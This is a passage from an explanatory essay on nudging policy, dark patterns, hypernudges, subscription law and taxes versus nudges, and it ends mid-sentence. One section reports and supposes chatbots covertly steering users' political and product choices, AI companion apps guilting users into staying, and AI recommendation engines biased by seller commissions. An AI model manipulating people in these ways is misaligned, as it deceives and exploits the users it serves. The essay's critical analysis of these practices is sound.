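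The team left the government in 2014 and became a company owned jointly by its employees, the government and the innovation charity Nesta, according to Research Live's *Cabinet Office ‘nudge unit’ spun-off as ‘social purpose company’*. Nesta later bought the whole company for £15.4 million. By then it had about 250 staff, had run more than 700 randomised trials and had worked with governments in over 50 countries. It now calls itself BIT. Nesta's *Four big shifts* explains that it combines behavioural science with design, artificial intelligence and the study of complex systems.

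The White House set up a Social and Behavioral Sciences Team in 2014, which stopped work when Barack Obama left office in 2017. The Office of Evaluation Sciences continued within the General Services Administration, the agency that manages federal buildings and purchasing. It says it has completed more than 90 impact evaluations since 2015, working with over 20 agencies. It has published a trial of letters about health insurance that involved 744,510 people.

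Much of the office's recent work isn't about nudges. GSA's *Capacity Assessment for Evaluation and Evidence Building* (2025) counts 21 evaluations of the agency's own programmes between fiscal years 2022 and 2025, only four of which measured outcomes or impact. It reports that staff cuts had made gathering evidence a lower priority across the agency. The office was still operating in June 2026, when it advertised for new evaluators.

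### Behavioural advice in the pandemic

In early March 2020, before Britain locked down on 23 March, officials worried that people would tire of strict Covid-19 measures imposed too soon and stop complying when it mattered most. This idea became known as "behavioural fatigue". More than 600 behavioural scientists signed an open letter asking the government for its evidence, and members of its own behavioural advisory group said the idea had not come from them.

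The official Covid-19 Inquiry concluded in November 2025 that the idea had no basis in behavioural science and had been damaging when the government needed to act quickly. It also cited modelling in which a lockdown one week earlier would have prevented about 23,000 deaths in England during the first wave. The delay had several causes, so we cannot attribute all those deaths to a mistaken theory of behaviour.

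The episode is better evidence about officials than about nudges, because the officials relied on an untested forecast of how people would behave and were considering a mandate, not a nudge.

### Safeguards

One safeguard is to publish every trial. The Office of Evaluation Sciences already requires its staff to write down their analysis in advance, have a colleague repeat it independently, and share all findings, including negative ones. DellaVigna and Linos used full records from the two American units to show how far journals had overstated the effects of nudges. A government that hires a consultancy such as BIT could write the same requirements into the contract. But publishing results does not ensure that anyone acts on them, as the 73 city trials show.

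Governments could also ban secret nudges. This would do little to weaken defaults, which seem to work about as well when people know about them. A ban would protect people from deception but not from officials' bad judgement, since an official can openly choose a default that suits hardly anyone.

Legislatures could help prevent slippery slopes by reviewing nudges regularly and voting again before anyone makes it harder to opt out. Rizzo and Whitman accept that people can sometimes resist a slippery slope by holding to an arbitrary line, such as 18 as the age of adulthood. A law could set such a line for defaults by requiring that people can always opt out for free with a single form. A later legislature could repeal that law, but it would have to do so in public.

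### Taxes and mandates come from the same officials

Replacing nudges with stricter rules wouldn't prevent officials' mistakes, because fallible officials make those rules too, as Sunstein and Thaler pointed out about bans. An official who misreads figures on the minimum wage may support a bad minimum wage law, which workers and employers can't opt out of. Glaeser's own examples of harmful paternalism include Prohibition, slavery (whose defenders claimed that it protected the enslaved) and laws against homosexuality, all of which were far more coercive than a nudge.

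The reply is weaker against Glaeser, because he often wants the government to do nothing. It works against him only where the law has to set some default, such as when a contract leaves a gap.

It also leaves his point about visibility unanswered. A government that adds two dollars to the price of cigarettes has to announce the figure, and smokers can campaign against it. If the government chooses a more frightening picture for the packet, voters have no comparable figure to argue about. To make the two policies equally easy to challenge, the government would have to publish its tests of the picture, including how much the picture upset people who went on smoking.

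## What happens when companies and algorithms design the choices?

Companies design most of the choice architecture that people meet in a day, and they do so to make money. This often suits their customers, since a shop that makes good products easy to find will sell more of them. But a company can also profit from its customers' mistakes, and an online company can test thousands of designs to see which bring in the most money.

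### When does competition reward exploitation?

In their 2015 book *Phishing for Phools*, the Nobel-winning economists George Akerlof and Robert Shiller argued that free markets exploit people's weaknesses as reliably as they meet people's needs. They define phishing as getting people to do things that serve the "phisherman" but not the target (quoted in a Cato Institute review). Akerlof told the IMF in 2015 that investors are always looking for unusual profits, so if someone can make money from a weakness, someone will. The book gives the example of Cinnabon, a chain that sells large cinnamon buns, and says that somebody else would have had a similar idea if Cinnabon had not (quoted by Econlib). Shiller told ProMarket that competition makes the trickery worse.

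Xavier Gabaix and David Laibson showed in 2006 why an honest rival may not win customers by exposing the trick. Suppose a hotel room costs $100 a night to provide. Half the guests carelessly run up $30 in extra charges that cost the hotel nothing, and the other half avoid the charges by taking $5 worth of trouble. The hotel earns an average of $15 per guest from the charges, so competition pushes the price of a room down to $85.

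A rival now offers rooms for $100 with no extra charges, and advertises to warn people about the first hotel. A careless guest who reads the advertisement could pay the rival $100, but she could also go back to the first hotel and avoid the extra charges, for a total of only $85 + $5 = $90. The rival would then have paid for advertising that helped a guest save money at its competitor.

If avoiding the charges took $20 worth of trouble, the other hotel would in effect cost her $105, and she would choose the honest one at $100. An honest firm therefore gains from exposing a trick when customers can't easily avoid it even once they know about it. Exploitation can also benefit some consumers. In the original example, careful guests pay $10 less than they would at the honest hotel, while careless ones pay $15 more. *Phorced to phish* uses game theory to argue that consumers can sometimes gain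 from a market in which every firm has to phish to survive.

Companies can also profit from helping people who know their own weaknesses. Klaus Miller, Navdeep Sahni and Avner Strulov-Shlain randomly offered readers of a European newspaper trial subscriptions that either renewed or ended automatically. Considerably fewer readers accepted the trials that renewed automatically, which suggests that many expected to forget to cancel.

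But enough people forget to cancel subscriptions that companies profit from their inattention. Liran Einav, Benjamin Klopack and Neale Mahoney used payment card records to study ten popular subscription services. Customers were much more likely to drop a subscription when their card was replaced and they had to enter new details. The researchers estimated that inattention raised the services' revenues by between 14 per cent and more than 200 per cent.

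### Employers and pension defaults

Employers can have a financial conflict of interest when they design retirement plans, though they might seem more trustworthy than subscription services because they have no obvious reason to want their staff to retire poor. Many American employers match part of what their employees save, so a default that raises saving also raises the employers' costs.

Bubb and Warren (2020), in *An Equilibrium Theory of Retirement Plan Design*, argued that competition for workers leads employers to cater to workers' mistakes about saving instead of correcting them. Workers who overestimate how much they will save also overestimate how much they will receive in matching contributions. An employer can therefore attract them with a generous match that it will never have to pay in full.

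This gives the employer a reason to want low contributions, but the default that produces them is not necessarily zero. A low default can reduce the savings of workers who would have chosen a higher rate if they had signed up themselves (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2015).

Suppose 100 employees each earn $50,000, and the employer adds 50 cents to every dollar they save. If they have to sign up to save, 70 save 6 per cent of their pay and 30 save nothing. If the employer enrols everyone at 3 per cent, the 30 who would have saved nothing stay at that rate, but so do 40 of the 70 who would have saved 6 per cent. If it enrols everyone at 6 per cent, all 100 stay at that rate.

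| Policy | Employees in the plan | Average saving rate | Matching cost per employee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees sign up | 70% | 4.2% | $1,050 |
| Default of 3% | 100% | 3.9% | $975 |
| Default of 6% | 100% | 6.0% | $1,500 |

With a default of 3 per cent, the employer can boast that everyone has a pension while spending less on pensions than before. In their working paper *A Positive Theory of Retirement Plan Design*, Bubb and Warren predicted that employers would adopt automatic enrolment only when it lowered some workers' savings by more than it raised others'.

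The theory fits the common combination of a low default and a matching contribution, but many employers may have chosen the low default innocently, by copying the 3 per cent example the US Treasury used when it approved automatic enrolment in 1998. The theory's prediction about when employers adopt automatic enrolment also looks too strong, since many adopted it even though it raised total contributions, at least initially.

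Chief Investment Officer's *Why Plan Sponsors Make Bad Plan Designers* reports that Bubb and Warren, in a paper with Patrick Corrigan, proposed banning matching contributions in plans that get tax advantages. The ban would remove the employer's reason to keep contributions low, but also a reason for employees to save. In SECURE 2.0, Congress instead required the default in most new plans to start at 3 per cent or more and rise by a percentage point a year until it reaches at least 10 per cent.

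### Sludge and dark patterns

A gym that lets people join online but makes them cancel by registered letter is using sludge. Members can still leave, but the trouble keeps some of them paying. Governments create sludge too, for example when they make poor families fill in long forms to claim a benefit. Some friction is useful, such as a bank's request to confirm a large transfer.

Dark patterns are interfaces designed to get users to act in the company's interest rather than their own. An online shop might show a false warning that only two items are left, or add insurance to the basket unless the customer unticks a box. A cancellation process that takes users through several unnecessary pages is both sludge and a dark pattern.

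Luguri and Strahilevitz (2021), in *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns*, tested how well such designs work. They asked nearly 2,000 Americans about privacy, then told them that they would be enrolled in an identity-theft protection service unless they declined. It would be free at first and then charge a monthly fee. No payments were ever taken, but the participants believed that their money was at stake, according to the University of Chicago Law School's *Dark Patterns*. Luguri and Strahilevitz randomly assigned them to one of three designs:

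- **Neutral:** participants could click "accept" or "decline", and 11 per cent accepted.
- **Mild:** the first screen offered only a recommended "accept" button and "other options". To refuse, people had to click through to a statement that they did not want to protect their data, and then give a reason. 26 per cent accepted.
- **Aggressive:** people who kept refusing also had to sit through screens about identity theft with a countdown timer, and then answer a confusingly worded question. 42 per cent accepted.

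The neutral group shows roughly how many people wanted the service, so about 31 of every 100 people shown the aggressive design signed up when they would otherwise have refused. The aggressive design made participants angry but the mild one did not, so a company that wants to keep its reputation may prefer mild dark patterns. The mild patterns had more effect on people with less education.

Raising the monthly fee from $2.99 to $8.99 did not significantly change how many people accepted. A second experiment tested the techniques separately. Hidden information, trick questions and obstacles to refusing worked best, while messages urging people to act quickly did not increase sales.

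Obstacles also had the largest effect in a field experiment on the notices that ask for permission to track people online. Farronato, Fradkin and Lin (2024) used a browser extension to randomly vary the design of these notices on real websites that participants visited. People accepted all tracking more than half the time even without dark patterns. Hiding the other options behind an extra click raised acceptance most, while purely visual tricks, such as making one button stand out, had smaller effects. A ban on misleading colours and button sizes would therefore leave companies free to hide options, which is more effective.

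### Amazon Prime

The largest American case about dark patterns concerned Prime, Amazon's paid membership for free delivery and other services. In 2023 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer law, sued Amazon, alleging that it had enrolled millions of people in Prime without their consent and deliberately made it hard to leave. To decline Prime, shoppers had to click a button that read "No, I don't want Free Shipping". Members had to confirm a cancellation on three pages, a process that Amazon's staff called "Iliad" after the epic about the long siege of Troy, according to PBS's *Amazon to pay $2.5 billion to settle FTC allegations*.

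The FTC also found internal documents in which one Amazon employee wrote that "subscription driving is a bit of a shady world" and another described leading people into unwanted subscriptions as "an unspoken cancer".

Amazon and the FTC settled on the fourth day of a jury trial that began on 22 September 2025. Amazon agreed to pay a $1 billion penalty and refund $1.5 billion to an estimated 35 million customers. It also had to provide a clear button for declining Prime and let people cancel the same way they had joined. Two executives paid nothing but must comply with the order for three years, as Goodwin's *FTC Settles with Amazon over Enrollment and Cancellation Processes for Prime Memberships* (2025) notes. Amazon said it had made the required changes years earlier, according to Axios' *Amazon reaches $2.5 billion settlement over FTC's Prime lawsuit* (2025).

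Because the case ended in a settlement, the jury never decided whether Amazon had tricked its customers. It is unclear whether the payment will deter other companies. The total comes to about $71 per affected customer, roughly half the price of a year's membership. A company could still profit if unwanted memberships typically lasted more than about six months, although Amazon also had to pay for the deliveries and services that those members used.

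### The law in December 2026

The main federal law on online subscriptions in the United States is the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act of 2010. Under the Act, a seller that treats silence as consent to a charge must disclose the terms before it takes payment details, get the customer's express informed consent, and provide a simple way to stop the charges (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining negative option billing*). The law does not define "simple", so the FTC has to argue its meaning case by case.

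In October 2024 the FTC announced a "click-to-cancel" rule that would have made cancelling at least as easy as signing up. The agency was then receiving nearly 70 complaints a day about subscriptions, up from 42 in 2021. But a federal appeals court struck down the rule on 8 July 2025, six days before companies had to comply, because the FTC had skipped a preliminary economic analysis that the law requires for rules with an impact of more than $100 million. The judges did not decide whether the rule was good.

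The decision brought back a 1973 rule that covers only plans in which a seller announces each shipment in advance (Kelley Drye, *FTC Relaunches Negative Option Rulemaking with New Questions, New Branding*). The FTC restarted its rulemaking on 11 March 2026. In its notice, it offered no draft rule and asked whether a new one was even necessary (Regulatory Oversight, *FTC Revives Negative Option Rulemaking*, 2026). Comments were due by 13 April (Gibson Dunn, *FTC Restarts Negative Option Rulemaking After Eighth Circuit Vacatur*, 2026).

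State laws on automatic renewal and a federal rule on telemarketing still apply (National Law Review, *FTC Seeks Resuscitate Click-to-Cancel Rule*, 2026). New York City has also adopted its own click-to-cancel rule, which takes effect on 1 October 2026 (Hanford-Ostmann and Barrett, *NYC's click-to-cancel rule takes effect Oct. 1*, 2026).

Some private companies have stricter rules than the federal government. Since 2020 Visa has required sellers to send customers a cancellation link at least seven days before a free trial turns into a paid subscription. Visa has a commercial reason to do this, because angry customers dispute charges with their banks.

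The European Union already bans unfair commercial practices in general, and its Digital Services Act bans manipulative design on online platforms. But the Act's ban does not cover ordinary online shops or practices that fall under other EU consumer and privacy laws. On 11 November 2026 the European Commission proposed a Digital Fairness Act that would extend the ban to every trader with an online interface, according to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026). The European Parliament and the member states' governments still have to agree on the proposal, which would apply 12 months after coming into force.

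The proposal lists designs that would always be illegal, such as false claims that stock is running out, pre-ticked boxes and nagging pop-ups. *Digital Fairness Act* (Stanciuc, 2026) adds that free trials could become paid subscriptions only if the customer actively agreed, and that people could cancel online in a few clicks. Under a companion proposal, the Commission could fine companies up to 6 per cent of worldwide annual turnover. *New EU rules on consumer fairness to protect consumers online* (EUbusiness, 2026) reports that the Commission expects the package to save consumers up to €13.7 billion a year, or about €30 per person.

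The rule on free trials applies research on defaults, so that someone who forgets about a trial would lose the service instead of paying for it. Another rule would let users turn off features that encourage compulsive use, but those features would stay on by default for adults. Many who would be better off without them may never change the setting.

In *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) welcome the Commission's power to add new dark patterns to the list without a new law. They want it to cover offline tricks too. They also note that the proposal treats continuing to use a service as a commercial decision. This matters for social media, where a company can profit from keeping someone on the app even if she never buys anything.

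### Hypernudges

A cafeteria director has to choose one layout for everybody, but a website can show each visitor a different one. The legal scholar Karen Yeung called this kind of steering a "hypernudge" in a 2017 article. A company collects data on what a person does, uses an algorithm to adjust what she sees next, and then updates the algorithm with her response and those of millions of others. A navigation app, for example, changes its directions as a driver moves and traffic builds up.

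Personalisation can make a nudge more effective. Suppose half of a shop's customers respond only to popularity ("bestseller") and the other half only to scarcity ("two left"). Showing everyone the same message influences half of them, but an algorithm that can tell the two groups apart can influence all of them. Personalisation can also help people, for example when a power company sends energy reports only to households likely to benefit.

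Yeung described hypernudges as highly potent, but her article makes a legal and ethical argument and does not measure their effects. The power of hypernudges depends on how well a company can predict who will respond to what. Researchers have had little success explaining why nudges work in one place and not another, but a company does not need an explanation if it can keep testing messages on the same customers.

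Hypernudges are harder to notice than ordinary nudges. Bovens wanted a watchful person to be able to detect every nudge, but someone who sees only her own version of a website cannot tell how it differs from other people's. Yeung doubted that asking users to accept a privacy notice solves this, because few can understand what they are agreeing to. Regulators or independent researchers would have to compare what different users see.

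The proposed EU law would restrict only some of this steering. It would ban advertisements based on sensitive data, such as health records, or on profiles of people the seller knows are minors. It would ban personalised prices only if they were likely to cause harm and the seller knew with reasonable certainty that the customer was a minor or vulnerable. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog points out that the Commission's impact assessment had favoured a broader ban on personalised advertisements that exploit people's vulnerabilities, but the proposal left it out.

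### Why clicks are a poor guide to what people want

A company that wants to please its users could still harm them by relying on the wrong measure. Many apps choose what to show by predicting what will keep people watching or clicking. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022), Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan compare such apps to a party host who sees guests finish a bowl of crisps and keeps refilling it, although the guests wish they could stop.

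In one mathematical model, a person decides deliberately whether to open an app, but an impulse can keep her there after she would rather leave. Suppose each of the first 10 minutes is worth 3 cents to her, and each further minute costs her 1 cent because she has better things to do.

| Version of the app | Time spent | Value to the user |
|---|---|---|
| Videos stop until she asks for another | 10 minutes | 30 cents |
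| The next video starts automatically | 25 minutes | 15 cents |
| An algorithm picks the hardest videos to resist | 50 minutes | −10 cents |

A company that judges the versions by time spent will choose the third, which is the worst for her. If she realises that the app makes her worse off, she may delete it, and her use will fall from 50 minutes to nothing. So maximising time spent can be a mistake even for a company that cares only about profit. But people also stay longer when the videos are better. To tell why they are staying, the company needs other evidence, such as whether they choose to come back or what they say they want to see.

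*Digital Addiction* (2022), by Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song, reports an experiment with about 2,000 American smartphone users. Participants who were paid to spend less time on social media, web browsers and YouTube for three weeks cut their use by 56 minutes a day, or 39 per cent. In the three weeks after the payments ended, they still used the apps 19 minutes a day less than the control group, which suggests that using them is partly a habit.

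Other participants got a tool for setting their own daily time limits. They had no financial reason to use it, but the tool reduced their social media use by 22 minutes a day, or 16 per cent. People who were happy with how much time they spent would not have needed it. From these results, Allcott and colleagues estimated that self-control problems cause 31 per cent of social media use.

That estimate depends on a model of habits and self-control, and the participants, who had answered advertisements and agreed to let an app track their phones, may have been unusually worried about their screen time. The effect of the limits is more direct evidence, and it shows that limits can help at least those who want them. A social media company that sells advertising has little reason to promote them, since they reduce the time people spend seeing its advertisements. A phone maker loses much less when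 its customers use social media less, so it is better placed to offer limits.

### Can chatbots steer people without their noticing?

A chatbot can tailor its words to each user and respond to objections, so it could influence people's choices more than a web page can. Suppose a company with 100 million users has its chatbot covertly argue for an economic policy whenever the topic comes up. Even if the chatbot persuaded only 1 per cent of them, a million people would change their minds.

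Shoppers may be easier to steer than voters. People may hold political views more firmly than opinions about products, and they often ask a chatbot directly which product to buy. In a 2024 experiment, Tobias Werner and colleagues found that a conversational assistant could steer people's product choices without most of them noticing.

Chatbots can also use emotional pressure to keep people talking. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), by Julian De Freitas and colleagues, examined popular apps that offer users an artificial friend or partner. When users said goodbye, the apps often replied with messages meant to make them feel guilty or hints that they were about to miss something. In experiments, such replies made people stay and send more messages, mainly out of curiosity or anger rather than enjoyment. A company that measured success by the number of messages would count this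 as an improvement.

### Sunstein's choice engines

Sunstein hopes that the same technology can protect people from their mistakes. In *Choice Engines and Paternalistic AI* (2024), he describes "choice engines", which would use artificial intelligence to recommend options that suit each person. A choice engine for cars could help drivers who focus too much on the purchase price by estimating what each model would cost them in petrol. Choice engines could also avoid a basic weakness of defaults, where one setting has to serve everyone. Sunstein warns that choice engines could themselves be biased, or could exploit their users' lack of information or self-control.

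Whether it does so depends largely on how its owner makes money. Suppose a seller offers the owner a $30 commission to recommend a washing machine that is slightly worse for the user. If she finds out, she will leave, and the owner will lose $100 in future business. The owner profits from the bad recommendation whenever:

commission > chance that she finds out × value of her future business

With a 10 per cent chance of discovery, the owner expects to gain $30 and lose $10 from dishonest advice. Honest advice is more profitable only if the chance is above 30 per cent, and few people learn how well the washing machines they did not buy would have worked.

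An owner who took no money from sellers would not face this temptation. Users could pay for the advice, or the law could require the owner to act in users' interest, as it often requires of lawyers and trustees. Independent testers could pose as customers with different needs and check whether the recommendations favoured sellers who paid higher commissions. The Digital Fairness Act would give people "clear rights" when they use an AI agent to buy things, according to EUbusiness, but Sibony and colleagues consider it an open question whether the proposal protects them well enough.

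Even an owner loyal to users would need to know what is good for each of them. An engine trained only on clicks would recommend more of whatever people find hardest to resist. Good recommendations are easiest for choices like the health plans that cost employees more than an alternative however ill they became, because an engine can identify those plans by arithmetic and anyone can check the answer. Recommending how much someone should save or how long she should spend online would require choosing which of her conflicting wishes to follow.

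## Would taxes, rules or teaching do more good than nudges?

A company that profits from people's mistakes would usually rather see the government nudge its customers than tax or regulate its products. Chater and Loewenstein, two behavioural scientists who advised Britain's nudge unit, now think their own field has helped such companies. In *The i-frame and the s-frame* (2023), they distinguish between policies that help individuals choose better under the existing rules (the i-frame, for "individual") and policies that change the rules, such as taxes, bans and public pensions (the s-frame, for "system"). Most of their own policy research took the i-frame approach, which they now regard as a mistake.

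Chater and Loewenstein argue that nudges achieve little, and that nudging means treating problems caused by bad rules as failings of the people who live under them. They worry most that nudges draw support away from stronger measures. Conly also wants stronger measures, but her reason is that people harm themselves, whereas Chater and Loewenstein put more of the blame on companies.

### Who benefits from blaming individuals?

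Loewenstein's favourite example is the carbon footprint, the amount of greenhouse gas one person is responsible for. He told Bittel, in *Why Climate Change and the Obesity Epidemic Are Not Your Fault*, that the idea came from the oil company BP. In his account, the oil industry first attacked climate science and, when that stopped working, began telling consumers that the problem was theirs to solve. He also cites Keep America Beautiful, a campaign created by drinks and packaging companies that wanted to avoid laws on returnable bottles. Its best-known advertisement ended with the words "People start pollution; people can stop it."

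These stories are good evidence of what the companies wanted people to think, but weaker evidence against behavioural scientists, who designed neither campaign. In their 2026 book *It's on You*, Chater and Loewenstein give many more examples and say that they and their colleagues unintentionally helped such companies.

A nudge can change many choices without doing much good. For example, when Swiss electricity suppliers made a more expensive green tariff the default, over 85 per cent of households and 75 per cent of businesses kept it for years. But a supplier can supply these customers with wind and water power that it would otherwise have sold to somebody else. A country that got 40 per cent of its electricity from wind and water before the change would then still get 40 per cent. The default cuts emissions only if it leads somebody to build more green power stations.

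Chater and Loewenstein (2023) argue in their reply to critics, *Where next for behavioral public policy?*, that many social problems persist because powerful groups profit from them, not because nobody knows the remedy. Governments knew early on that taxes and bans would reduce smoking, for example, but tobacco companies fought those measures for decades. If they are right, a better-designed leaflet for smokers does not address the main obstacle, which is the industry's opposition.

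### What defenders of nudging say

Sunstein replied in November 2026 that nobody thinks governments should only nudge. From 2009 to 2012 he ran the White House office that reviews regulations, and he says the Obama administration issued more than 2,000 in that time, most of them unrelated to nudging. People can support both graphic warnings and high taxes on cigarettes, or both labels and standards for fuel economy. He compares the critics to someone who objects to chemotherapy because it distracts from preventing cancer.

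Michael Hallsworth, who works for the Behavioural Insights Team, made a similar point in 2023. Chater and Loewenstein had quoted David Cameron, who said before he became prime minister that showing people their neighbours' energy use was "the best way" to get them to cut their bills. Hallsworth responded by quoting the claim, in a government report that helped to create the team, that behavioural science "powerfully complements and improves conventional policy tools". He also doubts that the line between individuals and systems is clear. For instance, a government that leaves its tax brackets unchanged during inflation is using a traditional policy tool but hardly changing the rules.

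Thaler (2023), in *Nudging is being framed*, agrees that the distinction is unhelpful. He adds that the critics ignore the politics of passing the laws they want, and that research on retirement saving is all about the system. SECURE 2.0 supports his last point, because it is a rule that requires employers to nudge their staff.

Loewenstein would go further, and told Bittel that it makes little sense to expect people who know almost nothing about investing to provide for their own retirement. The small long-run gains from automatic enrolment at American companies give this view some support, though they don't show that a compulsory system would be better.

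### Does a nudge reduce support for a tax?

In 2017 Thaler remarked that nobody had offered evidence that nudges displace stronger policies. According to *The Hidden Cost of Nudging*, David Hagmann, Emily Ho and Loewenstein responded by designing experiments, which they published in 2019. In the first, 201 people considered a carbon tax of $40 a ton. When the tax was the only policy offered, 70 per cent supported it. When people could also choose a nudge making green electricity the default, only 55 per cent supported the tax, although they could choose both. In a repeat with 800 people, the drop was smaller, at about 8 percentage points.

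In another experiment, offering the green nudge cut support for the tax from 45 to 26 per cent. Offering a pension nudge instead left support at 44 per cent, so people were not simply reluctant to approve two policies at once. Experienced people were affected too. Among 641 alumni of a public policy school, 76 per cent supported the tax if they considered it first, compared with 59 per cent if they considered the nudge first.

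False hope seems to be part of the explanation. Participants in the first experiment expected the nudge to be about as effective as the tax. In the last experiment, 60 per cent of participants supported the tax after considering the nudge, but 72 per cent did when the researchers explained how little the nudge would achieve. Support for the nudge hardly changed, so a government can reduce the problem by being honest about what its nudge will do.

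Other studies disagree about how general the effect is:

- In a Japanese field experiment published in 2017, households that had to list their energy-saving actions became less supportive of a carbon tax.
- Hagmann, Liao and colleagues (2023), in *Costly Distractions*, had 1,800 people read about policies aimed either at individuals or at the system. Those who read about individuals were more likely to hold individuals responsible, and to donate to a group that educates people instead of one that campaigns for reform.
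- Ghasemi, Almasi and colleagues (2025), in *Exposure to individual climate solutions does not reduce support for systemic solutions*, found no displacement among 303 Iranians, 308 Australian students and about 625 other Australians.
- A meta-analysis from 2019, which Chater and Loewenstein cite, found that taking environmental action slightly reduced people's support for environmental policies.

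The studies may disagree partly because they framed the question differently. Hagmann, Ho and Loewenstein presented one nudge and one tax as solutions to the same problem, so the nudge looked like a cheap alternative. Ghasemi and colleagues had people rate several lifestyle changes and then asked about government policies more generally.

Taxes can also displace other motives. In a large online trial, Bauer and Reisch (2024) found that consumers who cared about the climate bought more high-carbon goods under a carbon tax than under an import tax. They may have felt that paying the tax made up for the emissions.

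Sunstein's claim that there is "no reliable evidence" of displacement is therefore too strong, since researchers have repeatedly produced it in experiments. But he says he has never seen it happen in North America or Europe, and none of these studies traces a real government's decision to drop a tax. Newell, Vigouroux and Greenwell (2023), in *Expectations, opportunities, and awareness*, argue that chances for major reform are rare and that smaller measures can prepare the ground for it. Rizzo and Whitman fear this progression, warning that nudges lead to bans. Nudges can't generally both prevent stricter policies and bring them about. The history of smoking, where warnings came before high taxes, fits Rizzo and Whitman's view better.

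### How large a tax would match a nudge?

Even if nudges don't displace other policies, taxes might do more good. List, Rodemeier and colleagues (2026), in *The Value of Behavioral Policies*, compared the two using 1,289 estimates from 610 studies of electricity, cigarettes, flu vaccines, water and alcohol. They counted reminders, defaults, goal-setting and comparisons with other people as nudges. They also included health education, which others might call teaching, but left out payments, legal requirements, medicines and therapy.

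Their main measure is the equivalent price change, the price change that would alter behaviour as much as the nudge does:

equivalent price change = average effect of the nudge / price elasticity

The average nudge cuts electricity consumption by 4.75 per cent, about as much as an 11 per cent price rise would. This comparison uses an average price elasticity of 0.45, which means that consumption falls by 0.45 per cent when the price rises by 1 per cent (4.75 / 0.45 is about 11). A government would have to add about 1.4 cents to a price of 13 cents per kilowatt-hour to get the same result.

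The calculation for cigarettes needs an extra step because most studies record whether people quit, not how much they smoke. The average nudge improved the quitting measure by 7.5 per cent. Using studies that recorded both outcomes, List and colleagues estimated that this was equivalent to a 14 per cent fall in demand for cigarettes. Dividing that by a price elasticity of 0.49 gives an equivalent price rise of about 28 per cent, or $2.25 on an $8 packet. Without the conversion from quitting to demand, the figure would be only 15 per cent.

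| Market | Average effect of a nudge | Price elasticity | Equivalent price change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 4.75% less | 0.45 | 11% rise |
| Cigarettes | 14% less | 0.49 | 28% rise |
| Water | 6.5% less | 0.38 | 17% rise |
| Alcohol | 19% less | 0.57 | 34% rise |
| Flu vaccines | 35% more | 0.33 | 104% cut |

Nudges look more impressive in these figures than in the raw effects, partly because people respond weakly to prices in all five markets. The figures also explain why nudges are politically appealing. Rodemeier told Harford to imagine announcing an 11 per cent rise in electricity prices. Britain's new prime minister, Andy Burnham, instead made cutting the tax on electricity bills one of his first policies.

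### Value per dollar and value in total

The equivalent price change measures how much behaviour changes but not how much good the change does. For that, List and colleagues used the marginal value of public funds:

marginal value of public funds = what the policy is worth to people / its net cost to the government

A policy's score is its value to people divided by its cost to the government, so a policy that costs the government $100 and is worth $200 to people scores 2. The value includes the harm to others that the policy prevents, and it counts what people would pay if they understood their own mistakes.

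The electricity nudge shows how this works. A typical household uses 11,000 kilowatt-hours a year, so a 4.75 per cent cut saves about 520. List and colleagues assume that the nudge corrects a mistake, such as overlooking the cost of running an appliance, and that the price change with the same effect on electricity use measures the size of that mistake. Each kilowatt-hour saved is then worth 1.4 cents to the household. It also prevents 19 cents of climate damage. The total benefit is about 520 × $0.204 = $106 per household, and dividing this by the nudge's cost of $54 gives a score of about 2. The published figure, which allows for differences between households, is 2.03.

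About 93 per cent of that benefit goes to other people, so the electricity nudge mainly reduces pollution and only slightly helps the people it steers. With cigarettes, the estimated cost of smokers' own mistakes is $2.25 a packet, which is more than the 68 cents of harm to others.

A tax brings in money, so for taxes a low score is better. The electricity tax scores 0.34, meaning each dollar raised leaves people only 34 cents worse off, because the tax also reduces waste and climate damage. If a government raised a dollar this way and spent it on nudges, people would lose 34 cents and gain $2.03. Nudges also did better per dollar than the tax or subsidy in the other four markets.

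The ranking changes when List and colleagues compare the total gain from using each policy fully, starting from no taxes or subsidies. The table gives the gain per household per year for electricity and water, and per person for the rest.

| Market | Value per dollar spent on nudges | Total gain: nudge | Total gain: best tax or subsidy | Total gain: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | $2.03 | $104 | $744 | $746 |
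| Cigarettes | $19.95 | $104 | $69 | $108 |
| Water | $2.33 | $23 | $26 | $30 |
| Alcohol | $4.38 | $196 | $278 | $294 |
| Flu vaccines | $62.14 | $28 | $61 | $65 |

Taxes or subsidies do more good than nudges in four of the five markets, the exception being cigarettes. In electricity they do about seven times as much good, but the margin for water is only $3, so "four out of five" overstates their advantage. Harford compares nudges to draught excluders, which repay their cost many times over but will never warm a house as much as new windows.

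The sevenfold gain also requires a very large tax. By List and colleagues' formula, the best electricity tax equals the mistake plus the harm to others, or about 20 cents on a price of 13 cents. This tax would cut electricity use by about 70 per cent if people kept responding at the same rate, but elasticities estimated from ordinary price changes are a poor guide to its effect. Governments are also unlikely to try it. An 11 per cent tax would change consumption by as much as the nudge does, so it would do roughly the same good.

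### How much do the results depend on assumptions?

The calculation assumes that a nudge corrects people's mistakes completely. If it corrects only part of a mistake, the mistake must be larger than it looks:

average mistake = equivalent price change × price / share corrected

In the experiments by Allcott, Cohen and colleagues, labels corrected about 44 per cent of the average error for cars and 17 per cent for sugary drinks. If smoking nudges also correct 17 per cent, the estimate of the average smoker's error rises from $2.25 to about $13 a packet, which is more than the packet costs. A larger error strengthens the case for a tax, which the government can raise as high as it needs to. Under this assumption, taxes do more good than nudges in all five markets.

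A nudge may also work without correcting any mistake. If smokers cut down because a picture disgusts them, their response doesn't show how badly they had misjudged smoking, and the estimated benefit to them may not exist. This matters most for cigarettes and much less for electricity, where nearly all the benefit comes from reducing climate damage. That damage is uncertain too, but lowering the assumed cost of carbon dioxide from $181 to $51 a tonne did not change the ranking.

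Publication bias is a more serious problem for the nudge figures. List and colleagues found signs of it for electricity, cigarettes and flu vaccines. They corrected for it by giving each non-significant nudge result 1.64 times the weight of a significant one, and each non-significant price result 1.59 times. This shrinks the estimated effects of both nudges and prices, so most equivalent price changes, which are based on the ratio of the two, hardly moved. But the value per dollar of smoking nudges fell sharply.

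That correction is mild compared with DellaVigna and Linos's estimate that researchers write up only about a tenth of trials with no significant result. Large trials suggest much smaller equivalent price changes:

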